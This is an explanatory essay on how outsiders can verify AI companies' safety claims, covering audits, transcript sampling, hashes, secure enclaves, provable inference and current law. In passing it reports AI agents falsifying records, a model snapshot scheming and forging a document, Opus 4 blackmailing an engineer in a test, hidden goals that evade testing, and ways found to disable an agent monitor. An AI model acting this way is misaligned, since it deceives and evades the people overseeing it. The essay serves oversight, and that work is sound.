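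Deeper access also exposes more about the model. An evaluator who sees next-word probabilities may be able to work out the model's size and design. One who sees its internal activity might, in extreme cases, reconstruct some of its weights. Companies can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting evaluators work through a controlled interface. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 today, since contracts and existing technical safeguards can probably handle the remaining risks.

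Longer access can make the snapshot problem worse. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change a lot in the 20 business days before release, so a thorough evaluation may describe a version that nobody will use. This is less of a problem for a model used only inside the company, because the company has no release date to meet and can leave one version in place until the evaluators finish.

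Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, preferred testing on the developer's premises but considered it infeasible at the time. METR's embedded team at Anthropic has since shown that outsiders can at least work inside a company for long periods. But a reader still has to trust whoever gets access, and deeper access doesn't help a reader who thinks the evaluator is too close to the company.

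### Auditing the company

Evaluators test models, but some of the most important claims are about the company, such as whether it trained on a model's chain of thought or how it monitors its agents. Brundage and colleagues propose audits that would cover both the model and the company. Auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with its own policies and outside standards. They would need secure access to the model, training processes, governance records, staff and information about how the company divides its computing power. That information is sensitive, and it is the subject of the check that Anthropic dropped midway through METR's November assessment.

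Under the proposal, the company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, and the company's board and sometimes a regulator would get the full one. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers on controlled terms.

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, whereas the access levels describe what an evaluator receives. An AAL-1 audit matches the best of current practice. It relies heavily on what the company provides and mainly covers a particular system, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier developers. AAL-2 is the near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors would see more non-public information, take fewer of the company's statements on trust and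 look at the organisation as a whole. METR's embedded team may come closer to this than earlier evaluators did, although the paper appeared months before that arrangement began.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out deception serious enough to change their conclusions, so a company determined to deceive its auditors might pass any audit available today.

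Audits that fall short of that standard can still help a good deal. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that the company would have published a report even if it were unfounded, which caps the report's likelihood ratio at 20. If auditors would expose four out of five unfounded reports, that chance falls to 1% and the cap rises to 100.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's findings can also become misleading within days or weeks if the model or the software around it changes. They want every finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. METR did part of this in November, when it limited its judgment of low risk to the models Anthropic had on 15 July, so readers could see that it did not cover anything built in the nearly four months since.

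The proposal would create a lot of work for auditors, and some of the paper's authors are from METR and Apollo, so they have an interest in it, though they also know better than most what current access lacks. To address conflicts of interest, the paper calls for auditors to disclose financial ties, for standard terms so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and for a waiting period when people move between auditing and the industry. The waiting period would have covered the METR employee who received a job offer from Anthropic during an assessment.

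Brundage and colleagues propose that AI could summarise or analyse material too sensitive for auditors to see. This suggestion needs more caution, because auditors who saw only the summary would have little chance of catching the AI's mistakes. The Hugging Face investigators had the original transcripts and still took a while to catch some of Sol's mistakes.

### Checking sixty transcripts

An auditor does not have to read everything to test whether a company has described its transcripts fairly. Suppose a company reports results from several thousand runs, and its report misrepresents 5% of them, for example by counting an ambiguous remark as a threat. If the auditor picks *n* transcripts at random and the report misrepresents a share *m* of the whole set, then:

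chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

With *m* = 0.05 and *n* = 60, this is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The size of the full set hardly matters as long as it is much larger than 60. At an hour per transcript, one person could do the work in a week and a half, and the company would reveal only a small part of its records.

| Share misrepresented | Chance that 60 transcripts include one | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance |
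|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

The method suits claims about rates. If an auditor finds no errors in 60 random transcripts, miscounting is unlikely to have made a figure such as 84% far wrong. The method is poorly suited to claims that rest on one striking episode. If a company misdescribed only the most alarming transcript in a thousand, an auditor who sampled 60 would have a 6% chance of picking it, so auditors should also read every transcript that a report quotes.

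The auditor also has to recognise a misrepresentation when they read it. If 5% of transcripts contain one and the auditor notices only half of those, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 60 falls to 78%. In the Hugging Face case, agents had falsified part of the record in about 7% of transcripts. A random sample of 60 would almost certainly have included one of these, but an auditor without the agents' raw chains of thought might have believed the false log.

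The auditor must choose the transcripts, and must choose them from the complete set. The first batch in that investigation, for example, could not have served as a random sample because OpenAI picked it. Unless the set is fixed in advance, a company could also quietly correct or remove transcripts after learning which ones the auditor wanted.

### Fixing the record with a hash

A company could use a hash function to let an auditor check whether it has changed its test transcripts. The function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint. With a standard function such as SHA-256, changing one comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. The company could publish the hash of its transcripts on the day of the test and keep the transcripts secret. If it later showed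 them to an auditor, the auditor would recompute the hash and compare it with the published one.

For a large collection, the company would use a Merkle tree. It hashes each transcript, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating this until one hash remains, and publishes that hash. To prove that a transcript belongs to a set of 10,000, it needs to reveal only that transcript and 14 hashes. The auditor can therefore check the 60 chosen transcripts without receiving the other 9,940. *NanoZK* (2026) uses the same structure for a model's weights, so that a proof about one layer refers to one fixed set of weights.

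All this takes almost no effort. It also reveals almost nothing about the files, as long as the company adds random characters to short ones such as prompts, which outsiders could otherwise guess and check against the hash. Programmers have long used hashes to check that a download is intact, but in AI testing hashes appear mainly as parts of the prototypes described below.

If OpenAI had printed one hash in the o1 system card for the version it tested and another for the version it released, Mowshowitz would have known immediately that they differed. He could not have told from the hashes how much they differed, because a tiny adjustment changes a hash as thoroughly as months of retraining. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, suggest that companies could start more simply by giving each version an arbitrary identifier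 that reveals nothing about its design. But users would have to trust the company to apply the identifiers honestly.

A hash can show that a file has not changed since the company published the hash, but not that the file's contents are true. If a company invented its transcripts, they would still match their hash. A company could also prepare several versions of a file, publish a hash for each and later reveal only the version that suited it, so auditors should ask about every hash it has published. Publishing hashes of both the weights and the transcripts also does not prove that those weights produced those transcripts.

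### Running the test in a sealed computer

A secure enclave can help connect the model an evaluator tests to the one a company's staff use. An enclave is a sealed part of a processor that keeps its data encrypted, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that includes a hash of the program the enclave is running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how two parties who distrust each other could use an enclave to test a model. Both would approve the program in advance. The developer would supply the weights and the evaluator the questions. Neither would see what the other supplied, and the enclave would release only the agreed output. If the company's staff also used the model through enclaves, the attestations could show that the evaluator had tested the same weights.

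Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions to be available soon, because some Nvidia chips already support this kind of computing. They doubted that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced government. Outside evaluators mostly need protection from a company that wants to look good, which is a milder threat, but that company has physical access to the chips. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, adds that enclaves shift the reader's trust to the chip maker and the soundness of its secret keys and software. The method also could not be used by a company that runs its models on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

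Real trials have been limited. Bucknall and colleagues report that one team demonstrated a private evaluation in an enclave, but the setup could run only a benchmark and had to reveal the model's architecture to the evaluator. Charnock and colleagues note that all parties still have to be online at the same time.

These findings would be harder to verify through an enclave than a benchmark score would be. Apollo learned what the Opus 4 snapshot was doing by reading long transcripts. An enclave that released only a score would have hidden the badly configured script that made one of the snapshot's schemes less alarming. An enclave that released the full transcripts would give the evaluator nearly everything companies now try to protect with confidentiality agreements.

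### Keeping the evaluator's tests secret

Most discussion of access is about protecting the developer. Bucknall and colleagues argue that evaluators need privacy too, and call the difficulty of protecting both the mutual privacy problem. If a developer records test questions, they may end up in the training data of its next model, which will then do well on the test without having improved at anything else. A developer that knows how an evaluator scores answers can also train its model to score well by that method.

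They compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed and other signs to detect when a car was undergoing the official test, and changed how the emission controls worked the rest of the time. An AI developer could cheat more easily, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and runs the model on its own computers. It could give the evaluator a better-behaved version.

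Evaluators today mostly test a model through the developer's API, so the developer could see every question they send. Some developers offer certain customers the option of having no records kept, but Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether evaluators get this option or could confirm that the developer honours it. ARC Prize tested the o3 preview on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and kept its fully private set away from the API. This was reasonable, but the same caution may lead evaluators to withhold their best tests from the models they most want to understand.

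Developers argue that they can help evaluators more if they see the tests. After reading an early audit by ARC, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped ARC find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about its methods. OpenAI gives a similar reason for its setup guides. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer could offer most of this help by telling evaluators more about the model, without learning what they plan to ask.

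The public also has an interest in seeing the tests, and this conflict is harder to resolve. If Anthropic had kept its blackmail scenario secret, nobody could have objected that the scenario left Opus 4 too few options. An evaluator could partly solve this problem by publishing a hash of its test beforehand and the test itself once it is no longer in use. Readers would then know that the evaluator had not changed the test to suit the result, but they would have to wait to judge whether the test was good.

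Bucknall and colleagues also suggest a neutral intermediary who sees both the model and the tests and tells each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the developer would have to give up some control. Bucknall's team wrote in 2025 that it knew of no work on a cryptographic guarantee that a company was not recording an evaluator's questions.

### Proving which model answered

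Provable inference requires trusting mathematics rather than a chip. "Inference" means running a trained model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a provider first commits to a model, using a commitment that works like the hashes above, and can then prove that a given response came from that model. The proof is a zkSNARK, a short file showing that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing its secret inputs, in this case the weights.

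A model's answer comes from billions of multiplications and additions. Roughly, the provider records the intermediate results and turns the rules connecting them into equations. The checker tests a combination of these equations at randomly chosen points. If the provider cheated at even one step, the equations would almost certainly fail the test, so the checker does not have to repeat the whole calculation.

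Until recently, cryptographic proofs were too slow to be useful. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) stated in February that they were still thousands of times slower than running a model normally. In November, Anthropic and its academic partners released FlashProve, a prototype they tested on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. One GPU handled about 110 tokens a second. Committing to the weights took 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.

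Solberg's system, Sable, appeared the same month and makes different compromises.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
| Cost relative to running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Longest text covered | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Size of one proof | 19 MB | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds or more on one core |
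| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two figures have different baselines. Anthropic compared FlashProve with a standard program for serving models, while Solberg compared Sable with software that runs Sable's own version of the model. Solberg puts the price of a proof for a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, so proving 100 runs of that length would cost about six dollars, though proofs for a frontier model would cost more. Sable as built is meant for open models and for auditors, because its proofs would gradually leak a closed model's weights.

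A company could use such a system to support a published transcript. It would commit to a snapshot before a test and attach a proof to the transcript, for example the one in which the snapshot forged a legal document. Sceptics could then confirm that the snapshot gives those replies, even if the company never released the model. Pogorelec also mentions that outside evaluators currently cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one the company is serving, and that proofs against one commitment would let them check.

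FlashProve cannot yet do the first of these for a long transcript. An agent's reasoning and actions can run to millions of tokens, and the prototype handles at most 1,024. Solberg points out that, by default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most likely next one after the text supplied. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard. Neither setting verifies the random choices that make a model's answers vary from run to run, and a reply that somebody has cut short still passes as a valid shorter reply.

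Both systems also prove claims about a converted copy of the model, not the original. Ordinary models calculate with rounded decimals, which are awkward to prove anything about, so FlashProve and Sable each convert the model to whole-number arithmetic. On one standard set of texts, Sable's version of a 32-billion-parameter model picked the same most likely next token as the original 86% of the time. FlashProve's version disagreed with its original at 7% to 9% of positions. Over a long answer, such differences could easily determine whether a model that was close to making a threat actually made it.

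Song, an independent researcher, avoids the need for a stand-in by letting the company run its model as usual and then checking a random sample of the calculations. If a provider has faked half of the work, 105 random checks will almost certainly catch it. The method works well against a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, since nearly every calculation would then be wrong. At its default settings, however, the system may accept a response even if the provider has replaced almost half the words, so a company could probably rewrite the one sentence in which a model threatens an engineer and still pass. Stricter settings need more checks and cost more. Song has so far demonstrated complete proofs only on small models.

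Other proofs cover a whole test instead of a single reply. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a way to prove that a committed set of weights reaches a stated score on a public set of texts, without revealing anything else about the weights to the auditor. A company could not inflate the score or swap in different weights. But the texts have to be public, so the model may have trained on them, which evaluators try to prevent by keeping their tests secret.

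The FlashProve team has proved the protocol's security in Lean, but Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) lists Anthropic's suggested uses, which include confirming that an approved model is running and detecting tampering with a server. The list does not include auditing published test results, though the method could help with that.

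### What no proof can cover

Even if these tools worked perfectly, they would not resolve the most common doubts about a finding. If Anthropic had proved cryptographically that Opus 4 wrote every word of its blackmail transcripts, readers would still know no more about how it behaves in ordinary work. Scher and Thiergart concede that even without problems of security and authenticity, the science of testing models is too young to establish many important properties.

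A commitment also ties an answer to a particular set of weights without showing where those weights came from. A company that wanted an alarming headline could train a model to blackmail people, commit to that model and prove that it blackmails them. Readers would need evidence about the training, or proof that staff use the same model, and either would have to come from someone inside the company.

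Undisclosed tests are the hardest problem. A company could run ten tests, prove the result of one and say nothing about the rest. Even a flawless proof would not correct for that selection. Companies could make selective reporting harder by publishing a hash of every test plan, with its number of runs, before starting. If a company registered ten plans and revealed only one, readers would know that nine were missing and could ask about them. Its researchers could still try scenarios informally first and register only the promising ones.

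In principle, a company could rule out hidden runs by accounting for everything its chips did. Scher and Thiergart examine this idea for treaties that would ban very large training runs and find it difficult even there. A hundred runs of a short scenario take too little computing power to show up in such an accounting. For claims about runs this small, Scher and Thiergart see more promise in whistleblower schemes and interviews, which can reveal things that chip measurements would not. METR managed only one such interview before it published its review of Anthropic's sabotage report, so companies could do much more with a method that already works.

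## Whether companies should be obliged to allow checks

Nearly every check described so far took place because a company agreed to it, and companies can refuse. Anthropic refused to let AISI test a new model in September 2026 (Ruberry, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, 2026). This broke no law, because Britain doesn't require such tests.

A legal duty would take away companies' choice about whether to allow checks. But people who want much more outside scrutiny disagree about whether anything is precise enough to check yet, who should see the evidence, and whether forcing companies to comply would make them less open.

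### What the rules require now

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is unusually specific about internal models. Its strictest duties apply to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a framework that includes how they manage catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. Roughly every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk. The public doesn't see these summaries, and the law doesn't require anyone to check them against the underlying evidence.

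A company that releases a model must publish a report stating how far outside evaluators were involved, but it can comply by truthfully reporting that none were. It may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it cut and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. A company that makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk faces a penalty of up to $1 million, but only if someone discovers the problem.

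SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count as one, but not if it does so in a test designed to elicit that behaviour. Apollo's results on the Opus 4 snapshot would probably not have qualified. The exclusion is sensible, since otherwise companies would have to report an incident whenever such a test elicited deception, but it means they don't have to report many of the best-known findings.

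An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, complain that SB 53 kept SB 1047's concern with catastrophic risk but dropped the requirement for a third party to judge a model's safety. They also say that SB 53 dropped civil penalties, which overstates the change, because SB 53 also has penalties.

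New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, follows SB 53 closely. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an office inside the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers. Like SB 53, it doesn't require an outside audit.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most powerful general-purpose models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Companies can show compliance by following a code of practice, which most of the leading American developers have signed, though Meta refused. Charnock and colleagues note that signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The code normally calls for an independent evaluation before release, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. The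 company sends its full report to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary. The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it.

These powers are the strongest described here, but they depend largely on a model reaching the European market. The Act's preamble indicates that a model used for purely internal processes is not on the market, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. Lawyers could dispute whether a model that writes training data for a commercial successor is covered. A research prototype used only inside the company probably isn't.

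A US executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary arrangement for the federal government to examine powerful models early. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, the government can have up to 30 days with a model before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* lists classified benchmarks among the order's contents, so the public may never learn how a model scored. The framework for reviewing models is also secret, and in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of organisations asked the White House to publish it, arguing that Congress needs it to write laws and the public needs it to oversee the government.

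The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the broadest of these commitments but has the least legal force. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that President Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves", and *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules.

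| Rule or pledge | What it covers before or without release | Who sees the evidence | Must an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Regular summaries of risk from internal use | State emergency office | No |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Much the same, with faster incident reports | State oversight office | No |
| EU code of practice | Tests and a report before European release, but little for purely internal models | AI Office, with a summary for the public in some cases | Usually, before release |
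| June 2026 executive order | Up to 30 days of early access | Federal government | No, taking part is voluntary |
| White House accord | Internal controls and outside audits | Auditors or evaluators who work with the company | Promised, but not binding |

None of these would have obliged OpenAI to let three investigators read its agents' transcripts after the attack on Hugging Face, and Congress may not close that gap soon. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* argues that virtually every AI bill in Congress concentrates on testing models before public release, which would miss a model that a company keeps for itself. Some proposals do include independent checks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June draft, has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. A House member introduced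 the FRONTIER Act in July, and its full name, cited in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), includes independent evaluation.

### Whether there is anything to verify yet

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of verification is premature. In her view, companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general to prove or disprove cleanly, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. So she wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more concrete evidence first, by forming hypotheses and looking for inventive ways to test them, as scientists do.

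Cotra also wants them to publish as much of the evidence as possible, which she calls evidence transparency. Outside scientists would still have to trust that an evaluator wasn't lying, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence meant. She expects three benefits. Companies would learn enough about each other's safety methods to try them on their own models. Legal and social obstacles mean they rarely learn this much in private. Scientists with no stake in a company could help set standards, and readers could tell a rigorous evaluator from one that was friendly to the company.

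Cotra is largely right about the broad conclusions in risk reports. If a company writes that a risk is "very low", it is hard to name an observation that would show it was wrong. But those conclusions rest on narrower statements that people can check today. Anthropic's statement that it had put negligible training pressure on Opus 4's chain of thought was precise enough to be shown wrong, and METR's questions led the company to correct it. Companies could be required to let someone check such statements before the science of AI risk is mature.

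In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues have the opposite worry, that publishing more will never be enough. They argue that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential, and that most readers couldn't interpret them anyway. They therefore want professional auditors to have deep access to a company's confidential information. These auditors would choose their own measures instead of only confirming the company's, which is close to the open-ended investigation Cotra has in mind.

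The two proposals differ more over who would judge the auditors. Cotra leaves that to the scientific community, which can do it only if it sees the evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created to supervise auditors after the Enron scandal. The body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on the body's standards. They rely less on a general legal duty than on pressure from customers and insurers. For example, governments could require an audit before they buy a company's products. Because the audit would cover the whole company, this requirement could also cover models used only internally, but only at companies that want government contracts.

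METR's own proposal, from October 2026, is voluntary, and METR doesn't offer it as an assurance that any model is safe. As METR summarises it, a developer would work with METR to produce and publish evidence on three questions. METR would examine incidents inside the company and ask whether training could be hiding signs of something worse. It would also study whether internal agents could do serious harm undetected, and estimate how much AI is speeding up the company's progress. The Hugging Face investigation and the November assessment at Anthropic each tried to answer part of these questions.

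METR's 2025 *AI Action Plan comment* went beyond voluntary measures and recommended that the US government prepare to require reports of large training runs and outside oversight of developers' safety plans above some threshold. A voluntary scheme may help show what such a requirement should contain, but it lets companies help decide what METR learns. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR said that thorough investigators would need to run the models involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The three investigators who went to OpenAI could not run the main model or study its training.

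Seth and Sankarapu doubt that most of these checks could establish what lawmakers want to know. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other frameworks, and argue that many now assume evidence can show that a model has no hidden objectives or won't escape control. Tests of behaviour can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they can't rule out a hidden goal, because a model that conceals one during testing produces the same results as a model without one.

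If a model conceals a hidden goal perfectly, a clean test has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and provides no evidence about whether the goal exists. But concealment may be imperfect. If a model with a hidden goal revealed it in one evaluation in five, ten independent clean evaluations would lower the odds of such a goal by almost 90%. Seth and Sankarapu would probably reply that the ten are not independent, since a model that has learned to recognise one test will recognise others like it. That is a good reason not to treat a long list of clean tests as proof, but the list is still some evidence.

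Seth and Sankarapu want to limit how much weight laws give to behavioural tests and to let evaluators look inside the model. They cite work on linear probes, simple programs that read a model's internal activity, which caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers in realistic scenarios while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if only one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, the probes would raise more than 100 false alarms for every lie they caught. Nobody knows whether a probe that works on lies researchers set up would also catch one they hadn't thought of. Perhaps for such reasons, Seth and Sankarapu want to add these methods to voluntary arrangements before anyone makes them compulsory. A law that locked in today's tests could lead companies to put their effort into passing them.

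### Whether compulsion would discourage candour

A company that must disclose every alarming result has a reason not to look for any. According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR has acknowledged this problem but still asks developers to share more about training and about unreleased models.

A law that makes companies publish all their test results may lead them to run fewer tests, and how many fewer matters. Suppose a company's tests would turn up ten alarming results a year, and it would choose to publish three. If the law makes it publish all of them and it responds by running half as many tests, the public learns of five results instead of three. In this example, the public learns more as long as the company keeps more than 30% of its testing. But the company now finds only five problems instead of ten, so it can't fix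 the other five.

The objection is therefore serious against a duty to publish but much weaker against a duty to admit outside testers, because a company can't protect itself by not looking if an evaluator decides what to look for. A law could also require certain tests on internal models without requiring anyone to publish the results. Readers would then at least know that the tests had taken place, so they could infer more from a company's silence about the results.

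Mandatory checks could still make companies more guarded with auditors. Under threat of penalties, OpenAI might have told METR less about Sol's misbehaviour, and Anthropic's lawyers might have answered METR's follow-up questions more vaguely. Brundage and colleagues suggest limited legal protection for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established practice and companies remain liable for harm.

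Voluntary cooperation has made evaluators less candid too, as METR's concessions to the companies in its pilot showed. METR concluded that future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public. It could negotiate these standards with willing companies, but not with those that refuse to take part, and companies with something to hide have the most reason to refuse. This seems a bigger problem than some loss of informality, because a company that answers through its lawyers still gives an evaluator more to question than one that doesn't take part.

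### Whether trusted intermediaries are enough

Companies that can't publish all their evidence can show it to somebody the public trusts. Anthropic gives this as its reason for working with outside evaluators. It wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but it says some of the relevant information could help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

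An intermediary works well when the question has a definite answer. A competent auditor can determine whether a company trained on a model's chain of thought or followed its own policy, and a second expert with the same records would probably agree. An intermediary works less well when the evidence is open to interpretation, because readers then rely on its judgment as well as its honesty. Much of the redacted evidence in METR's November assessment was of this kind.

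Financial auditors can report in a page or two because accountants have agreed on rules for what counts as revenue or debt. AI evaluators have no such rules for deciding how likely a model is to escape control. Until they have them, Cotra has the better argument on such questions. However, her own example shows how hard full transparency is. She writes that a careful reader of the Hugging Face report can interpret it about as well as she can. But she and her colleagues saw more than a thousand transcripts, and OpenAI allowed them to publish 30 excerpts, so readers who can dispute their reasoning still have no way to judge which excerpts they chose to show.

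Every intermediary is also another place from which secrets can leak. To prevent this, METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers on an evaluation read what the model writes. Even so, METR (2026) disclosed two incidents that it regards as near-misses. In March 2026, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes it lost no sensitive information.

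If each organisation holding a company's secrets has an independent 2% chance of leaking them in a year, then:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.98ᵏ

where *k* is the number of organisations. This is 2% for one intermediary, about 10% for five and 18% for ten. These are only illustrative figures, but they show why a company might accept METR and refuse a longer list. Relying on one evaluator has a cost too, because nobody is in a position to notice its mistakes. A reasonable compromise would give a second evaluator the evidence behind the most important conclusions and leave the rest with the first.

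### Parliament asks for the missing evidence

In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter of 4 September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, asked the British government whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the attack on Hugging Face. Later that month, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) listed possible questions for the four companies, including whether the law should require safety testing before release.

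On 27 November that committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, about METR's November assessment. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Byrne asked for the complete report by 4 December or an explanation of each redaction.

White refused on the day of the deadline. The reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), gives one reason for all the redactions: the information is highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

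Byrne replied the same day in a second letter under the same title (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but said this did not rule out showing them to the committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also said White's reasoning reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

That last criticism is less persuasive than the request. Anthropic believes that AI development is moving dangerously fast, so it can sincerely believe that helping its rivals move faster would endanger the public. Publishing a single fact about training could both cost the company its lead and make everyone less safe, so nobody can tell from the redacted page whether the company was protecting itself or the public.

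If the danger is that rivals will copy a method, a committee that doesn't build AI could safely read about it, as long as it kept the secret. Anthropic's one fair objection is that members can't easily be sued for what they say in Parliament, so a confidentiality agreement would bind them less tightly than it binds METR. AISI could meet that objection by reading the report on the committee's behalf and advising it. If Anthropic refused even this, the commercial explanation would look weaker, but not by much. Suppose a company with only commercial reasons would refuse half the time, out of general caution, and one hiding something embarrassing would refuse 90% of the time. A refusal would then be 1.8 times as likely from the company hiding something.

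Timing can also help to distinguish the reasons for redaction. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes an exercise in which a METR researcher working inside Anthropic found fairly simple ways to disable the system that monitors the company's AI agents. Publishing the instructions immediately would have been reckless, but there is much less reason to keep them secret once Anthropic has fixed the weakness. Giving each redaction a reason and an expiry date would make it harder for a company to cite public safety when it is withholding information for convenience. SB 53 requires companies to describe and justify redactions, but it lists trade secrets and public safety together as grounds and sets no date for releasing the redacted material. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that auditors could attest that redactions are reasonable, as METR did for Anthropic's first sabotage report.

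*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* accepts that transparency about unreleased models sometimes conflicts with security. It recommends instead that companies publish how they make safety decisions and protect whistleblowers who report departures from company policy. These measures would reveal few technical secrets, but they wouldn't help the committee judge whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research as much as METR thinks.

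House of Commons committees have the power to send for papers, but the House has few practical ways to enforce a request against a company in California. Anthropic can therefore treat Byrne's letter much as it treats a request from an evaluator. But according to White's reply, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. To enforce such a limit, a government would have to measure the speed, which would require the kind of evidence that Anthropic has so far declined to show Parliament.
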